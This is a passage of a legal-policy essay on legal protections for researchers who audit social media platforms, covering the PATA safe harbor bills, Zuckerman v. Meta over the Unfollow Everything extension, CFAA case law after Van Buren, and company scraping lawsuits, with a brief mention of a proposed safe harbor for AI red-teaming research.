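People who post in public have not agreed to take part in a study, and automated collection can gather their posts in bulk. Krishnan and her co-authors replied that outside research often protects users' privacy from the platform itself. Kashmir Hill, one of the five people behind the 2018 request, and other reporters at Gizmodo built a tool to study Facebook's friend suggestions. The tool kept the data on users' own computers unless they chose to share it. The reporters learned that Facebook was suggesting sex workers to their clients as friends, even when the workers had carefully kept their two identities apart. Facebook sent Gizmodo a cease-and-desist letter.

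The example shows why such research matters, but it involved volunteers, so it does not answer the objection about people who never agreed. To answer that objection, the white paper relied on the bill's privacy conditions and a comparison with the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, which sometimes allows research on medical records without patients' consent. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because HIPAA normally requires a review board to approve such research first, while under the safe harbor nobody checks a project unless someone sues. Medical records are far more sensitive than public posts, though.

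Another reason Facebook gave for rejecting the 2018 request, according to the white paper, was that it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad ones. Krishnan and her co-authors answered that the law draws such distinctions elsewhere, and that a project would lose its protection if it turned out to be malicious. Platforms could still block and sue anyone who did not meet the conditions.

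The bill would not give anyone new technical access to platform data, so a dishonest collector would gain only a legal defense, which should fail once the facts came out. Its failure would not help users whose data had already leaked. Still, the risk of dishonest collectors is a weaker objection to the bill than to a policy of giving researchers special access.

A harder objection to answer is that researchers would not know whether the safe harbor protected them until a court ruled. Krishnan and her co-authors criticized contract law in the white paper because few researchers can afford to defend themselves in court, yet a researcher might have to do so under the safe harbor. They expected platforms to raise many disputes informally first, which would give researchers a chance to show that they had complied. Clear FTC rules would also help, but a graduate student would still have much less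 certainty than with advance approval. Advance approval would require a gatekeeper, which Krishnan and her co-authors chose to avoid.

### From the white paper to Congress

Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar had already put the Institute's safe harbor, almost word for word, into a 2021 draft of PATA, but left out the ban on giving data to the government. They and Senator Bill Cassidy introduced the bill on December 21, 2022, days before that Congress ended. It gave the FTC a year to write the rules, which had to require researchers to avoid collecting, without users' consent, non-public information that readily identified them.

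PATA contains a separate data access program with the gatekeepers that Krishnan's draft avoided. Researchers at US universities and nonprofits could ask the National Science Foundation to approve a project, and platforms would then have to supply the data. Nobody could challenge the approval decisions in court. The FTC would review each analysis for personal information and trade secrets before publication.

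Coons reintroduced the bill in June 2023 with minor changes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate*. The bill text from the U.S. Congress kept the safe harbor nearly intact, but the bill then stalled. In May 2024, Representative Lori Trahan filed a nearly identical safe harbor as an amendment to a House privacy bill, but the subcommittee adopted no amendments at that session, according to Perrino (2024) in *Push for Independent Research in Tech Accountability Legislation*. Perrino's sources blamed industry lobbying and conservative worries about censorship and regulatory overreach for the removal of a research program from a separate bill on children's online safety.

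In 2025, Coons drafted a stand-alone version of the safe harbor as a U.S. Senate amendment to the STOP CSAM Act, a bill on child sexual abuse material. The Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the underlying bill on June 12, according to *Senate Committee Unanimously Advances Hawley, Durbin Bill Stopping Child Sex Abuse Materials* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office.

The Institute's 2022 draft would block any civil claim over the collection, including one from a user. The amendment would block only claims by platforms and their owners or operators, so users could still sue over their privacy. It also states that collection meeting its conditions is not, by itself, unauthorized access, which would settle much of what *Van Buren* left open. And it would restore some protection from the government by barring it from forcing researchers to hand over information about an individual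 for an investigation of that person.

The amendment clearly helps auditors by expressly covering public information that a platform recommends to a research account, including an account designed to see what minors see. It has no minimum number of users, but it probably excludes most job boards because a platform must "predominantly" provide a community forum for content from users.

Coons and Cassidy introduced the current version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), on December 1, 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. They announced it in January 2026 with endorsements from Mozilla, the American Psychological Association and others, which Senator Chris Coons's office listed in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). PRIA's bill tracker, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, shows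 no roll-call votes. According to the tracker's summary, the bill includes protection from lawsuits by platforms, as Coons's amendment did, and keeps the threshold of 50 million users. Congress has not enacted any version, and this one will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, called the bill "a vital step in the right direction" in *Knight Institute Welcomes the Introduction of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. She said researchers still worked under the threat of serious legal liability.

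### A separate proposal for AI models

None of these bills would clearly protect someone testing a chatbot, because a conversation between one person and a model is not a public interaction between users. Shayne Longpre and colleagues addressed that kind of research in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The paper's co-authors include Arvind Narayanan, one of the researchers the Institute represented in its 2018 request to Facebook, but not Krishnan.

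Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. To tell honest testers from abusers, a company could let independent reviewers approve researchers or hear appeals against suspensions. The promise not to suspend accounts covers the gap in Krishnan's bill, but like the 2018 request to Facebook, the plan depends on each company's consent.

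More than 100 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and a different group of co-authors, proposed standard reports for flaws in AI systems, company disclosure programs that protect people who report flaws, and a shared way to send reports to every affected developer.

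## Zuckerman v. Meta and the legal risk since Van Buren

With the safe harbor stalled in Congress, Krishnan looked for protection in a 1996 law. On May 1, 2024, she and her colleagues sued Meta on behalf of Ethan Zuckerman, a media scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Zuckerman wanted to release a browser extension called Unfollow Everything 2.0 but feared that Meta would sue him if he did. Krishnan later argued the case in court.

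### The tool and the threat to its predecessor

A Facebook user's newsfeed draws on posts from the friends, groups and pages she follows, which an algorithm ranks by how much they are likely to interest her. If she unfollows a friend, his posts disappear from her feed, but they remain friends and she can still message him and visit his profile. Facebook mostly makes users unfollow accounts one at a time. Zuckerman's extension would unfollow them all at once, leaving the feed blank or nearly so. It would also save an encrypted list on the user's computer so that she could undo the change.

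Users could also join a study, which Knight First Amendment Institute's *Complaint* (2024) describes in detail. The extension would turn each participant's feed off and on in alternate weeks, log how long she spent on Facebook and count the accounts whose posts she saw. It would send Zuckerman the number of accounts but not their names or posts. He expected people without a feed to spend less time on Facebook, feel more in control, be no less satisfied and see posts from fewer friends. Comparing each participant with herself controls well for differences between people. But people who install a tool to empty their feeds probably dislike them more than most users do, so the results might not apply to users in general.

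Louis Barclay, a programmer in Britain, had built the original Unfollow Everything after spending days clearing his own feed by hand. Thousands of people downloaded it, and academics at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland used it to study how the newsfeed affected people's happiness and time on the site. In July 2021, Facebook's lawyers sent Barclay a cease-and-desist letter. They told him that automating actions on Facebook broke its terms, banned him permanently from Facebook and Instagram, and demanded that he never again build a tool that interacted with either. They said they would treat any further activity on the platforms as "intentional and unauthorized access to its protected computer networks".

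Barclay took the tool down. Facebook's lawyers offered to let him ask for his accounts back if he signed an agreement that would make him liable for at least $30,000 for breaking it. He refused. The phrase about protected computers echoes the CFAA, and the lawyers used it only a month after the Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren*.

### A shield written for filtering software

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. Krishnan relied on a separate, little-used clause, Section 230(c)(2)(B), which protects people from civil liability for providing "the technical means to restrict access" to material that the provider or user considers objectionable.

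EFF's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), which two other civil liberties groups joined, traces the clause to a 1995 House proposal. The Senate wanted to criminalize sending indecent material to children online. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden proposed encouraging software that let families filter content themselves. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a software maker sued an antivirus company whose product blocked its program, and the Ninth Circuit applied the clause to the antivirus company.

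Krishnan and her colleagues argued that Zuckerman's extension was also a filter that would keep posts out of the feeds of people who objected to them or to the order in which Facebook showed them. "Users don't have to accept Facebook as it's given to them," Krishnan said in a statement on the Knight First Amendment Institute's page for *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* In an October 2024 interview with the institute, she acknowledged that there was little case law on the clause and that courts had not yet applied it to tools for social media users.

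Meta filed its *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2024) on July 15. Techdirt's *Meta Tells Court Section 230 Shouldn’t Empower Users And Third Party Apps* (2024) quotes Meta's objections to the Section 230 claim. Meta argued that the clause did not excuse Zuckerman from his contract with Facebook, that he probably was not a provider of an "interactive computer service", and that the extension would restrict the "availability" of posts but not "access" to them.

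The last objection has some basis, since users could still find every post by visiting their friends' profiles. But a spam filter also leaves messages where the recipient can find them, and Krishnan pointed out in her interview that courts had applied the clause to spam filtering. On whether Zuckerman counts as a provider, EFF compared the extension to Kaspersky's software, which qualified because it connected customers to update servers. Techdirt thought the question did not matter, because the clause also protects users.

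The contract objection is harder to dismiss. The Ninth Circuit has allowed some contract claims despite the better-known part of Section 230, and Zuckerman had used Facebook since 2007. EFF answered that those cases concerned promises platforms had made to users, and that the clause would be worthless if a platform could ban filters in its terms. That is a good reason to protect filtering, but it does not cover the other things a researcher might want an extension to do.

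EFF conceded that the clause protects only functions that restrict access to material. Logging how long someone spends on Facebook does not restrict access to anything, so Zuckerman could have won protection for the unfollowing and still faced a claim over the study. Ad Observer, the New York University extension that collected political ads, would have had an even weaker claim to protection because it did not filter anything. The clause also does not prevent federal prosecutions. The lawsuit's alternative claims about contract and hacking law were therefore more useful to most people who audit algorithms.

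Goldman, in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds*, questioned combining a filter with research software. He trusted Zuckerman to behave ethically but thought a court might worry about other researchers who used the same arguments. He also asked what a victory would accomplish if Meta could still block the extension by technical means. A victory would at least have removed the threat of a lawsuit, which had stopped Barclay.

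### The contract and hacking claims

Krishnan and her colleagues asked the court to declare that, if Section 230 did not apply, the extension did not violate Meta's terms, the CFAA, or California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. They argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute complaint that Meta's terms governed what people did while logged in to Facebook, and that Zuckerman would not log in to run the extension. The users who did log in would only be automating something Facebook already let them do. Krishnan and her colleagues also argued that if the terms did forbid the extension, the court should refuse to enforce them because federal and state policy favored giving users control.

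Meta replied that the extension "would patently violate" its ban on automated data collection, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Judge To Toss Professor's Suit Over New Research Tool*. Meta had already won on this point against BrandTotal, an analytics company that paid volunteers to share data through an extension. Judge Joseph Spero of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. BrandTotal Ltd. et al* (2022) that BrandTotal had broken Meta's terms by collecting data automatically, even though its users had opted in. The noncommercial purpose of Zuckerman's study does not change what the contract forbids. Meta's terms also barred people from helping others break them, which weakens the argument that only Zuckerman's users would be acting.

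Krishnan and her colleagues made two arguments for the CFAA claim. First, they argued that Zuckerman would not access Meta's computers at all, because the extension would run on users' machines and contact Facebook only when users told it to. Second, they argued that even if a court decided he did access them, he would do so as his users' agent and reach only data they were allowed to see. In their view, a ban on collecting that data automatically would not make the access illegal. They made the same arguments about the California law.

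The second argument fits *Van Buren* well. Its weak point is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit case about continuing after a cease-and-desist letter. Power's users had also agreed to let it into their accounts, but the court held that their consent was not enough once Facebook had objected. Zuckerman could say his extension would act from each user's own browser, but he might have had trouble relying on his users' permission after Meta sent him a letter. The California law is a separate risk because it covers taking data "without permission", so a court need not interpret it the same way as the CFAA.

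Meta's lawyers did not need to win any of these arguments if the case was premature. MediaPost's *Meta Battles Researcher Over Access To Data* quotes them as writing that Meta's terms and the hacking laws "focus on specific, technical conduct", which a court could not assess before the extension existed. This argument had some merit. In the original complaint, the user's browser sends the unfollow requests to Facebook. EFF, citing the amended complaint, wrote that users would rely on the extension's own servers to communicate with Facebook's. Whether Zuckerman was accessing Meta's computers could depend on that difference.

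### Why the judge dismissed the case

Zuckerman had a detailed design in pseudocode, a plain outline that engineers turn into working code, and a cybersecurity expert had reviewed it. By the time of the amended complaint, he had also assembled a team of engineers and applied for ethics approval, and he expected to finish the extension within six weeks of a favorable ruling. Krishnan told MediaPost that these "significant and concrete steps" were more than enough for the court to hear the case.

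Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley disagreed. She ruled from the bench after a hearing on November 7, 2024, and issued her written order on November 22. Corley (2024), in *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, held that the dispute was not ripe because nobody could be sure how the finished extension would interact with Facebook. She wrote that "the dispute must be about this tool, not a tool," and reasoned that if she ruled on the extension's general purpose alone, the case could be about any extension that automated something on the site.

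She also found that Zuckerman had not shown a reasonable fear of being sued, because he and Meta had never communicated about the extension. Meta's threats against Barclay and other developers did not count, since Zuckerman had no connection to those developers. He had cited *3taps v. LinkedIn*, in which a company was allowed to sue after LinkedIn took action against a similar business. Corley noted that 3taps had contacted LinkedIn first and shared a part owner with that business. Even if the case had been ripe, she would have declined to hear it, because a ruling on an unbuilt extension might not have settled the dispute.

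The court's ruling about the code is easier to defend than its ruling about Zuckerman's fear of Meta's response. Meta had threatened the maker of a nearly identical extension and banned him for life, so Zuckerman had good reason to expect the same treatment. Writing to Meta first would have strengthened his argument that the court should hear the case, but it might also have prompted a cease-and-desist letter, which under *Power Ventures* could make later access riskier.

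In *Sandvig v. Barr*, by contrast, Judge Bates let Mislove and Wilson proceed with funding and ethics approval but no software. Zuckerman had a more detailed design, though he was still waiting for ethics approval. The outcomes differed partly because Mislove and Wilson were challenging a criminal law on free speech grounds, and courts are more willing to hear such cases early. Zuckerman wanted a declaration of his rights against a private company, which had not yet taken a position on his extension. Corley did not discuss *Sandvig*, which did not bind her. But a researcher who wants to sue a platform in advance will probably need working code.

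Krishnan said in a Knight First Amendment Institute statement that she was "disappointed the court believes Professor Zuckerman needs to code the tool" first, and that she looked forward to the court considering the Section 230 argument later. Corley had dismissed the case without prejudice, which left Zuckerman free to sue again. The institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* page now lists the lawsuit as concluded, shows no new filing and still describes the extension as unreleased.

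### Public pages and the return of contract law

Other courts did reach some of the questions *Van Buren* left open. After the Supreme Court sent back *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ again in April 2022. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which workers might quit. The judges reasoned that a page anyone can open has no gate to lift or lower, so scraping it is probably not access "without authorization", even after a cease-and-desist letter. They were deciding only whether to uphold a preliminary injunction, so this was not a final ruling on the CFAA.

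hiQ still lost. In November 2022, a district judge held that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited both hiQ's scraping and the fake accounts its contractors had used. The next month, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site. It also accepted liability under the CFAA and California's computer-crime law over the contractors' use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. A settlement sets no precedent, but that part is a warning to anyone planning to use research accounts.

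Contract law also has limits. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, a January 2024 case against a company that sells scraped data, the same judge held that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out. The ruling supports Krishnan's reading of the terms as rules for people using Facebook, but it would have helped Zuckerman less because his users would be logged in.

X sued a research nonprofit, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in 2023 over its reports on hate speech. X alleged that the group broke its contract by scraping posts and violated the CFAA by using someone else's login to a data service. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and that the losses X claimed under the CFAA did not come from harm to computers or data. X had sought compensation for losing advertisers who left after reading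 the research. The ruling makes it harder to use a scraping claim to recover money lost through bad publicity, but the group still had to defend itself for eight months.

### What prosecutors promised

On May 19, 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines this as testing, investigating or fixing a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. An audit for racial bias in job rankings would not normally qualify.

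Another part of the policy helps auditors more. It bars prosecutors from charging someone with exceeding authorized access merely for breaking a website's terms. For a charge, the off-limits area must be closed by computer code or configuration, which is close to the authentication test Bates used in *Sandvig*. In announcing the policy, the department said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites would not by itself warrant charges. Creating such accounts was much of what Mislove and Wilson had wanted to do.

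Under the policy, prosecutors may still bring a case if a site's owner has clearly revoked permission in writing, so cease-and-desist letters remain a danger. The policy gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court, and a later administration can change it. It does not bind companies or state prosecutors.

It also did not prevent the prosecution of Timothy Burke, a Florida journalist who obtained unaired footage of a Fox News interview with the rapper Ye. In February 2024, federal prosecutors charged him with conspiracy, six CFAA offenses and seven offenses under the federal wiretap law. They accused him of using stolen credentials to find video streams. His lawyers said that the login he used had been posted publicly and that anyone with the web addresses could open the streams. The case therefore raised the question of whether a password still counts as a closed gate after someone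 has published it, rather than whether Burke had broken a website's terms. A researcher who finds credentials online should not assume that publication makes them legal to use.

### Company lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

Companies have continued to use the CFAA against scraping, with mixed results. In *Ryanair v. Booking.com*, a jury found in 2024 that Booking had violated the law by having another company collect fares from a part of Ryanair's site that required an account. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved the $5,000 in losses it needed to sue. That threshold could protect academic auditors, whose small projects seldom cost a platform much. It does not apply to an ordinary contract claim, however.

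Some companies have turned to copyright law instead. In late 2025, Reddit and Google each sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes search results, under the federal ban on bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted work. Neither suit targeted academic research, but researchers sometimes bypass similar barriers, and a narrow reading of the CFAA would not protect them from such claims.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* bears most directly on Krishnan's argument that an extension acts as its user's agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's computer-crime law. Perplexity's browser, Comet, could log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. Perplexity argued that it had the customer's permission. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon was likely to succeed because it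 had not itself given permission. The Ninth Circuit then paused the order during Perplexity's appeal.

Data donation for research relies on the same kind of consent as the shopping assistant, though some of Amazon's objections would not apply to a small opt-in study. If a customer cannot authorize software to enter her own account after the platform has objected, volunteers may not be able to authorize a researcher's software either.
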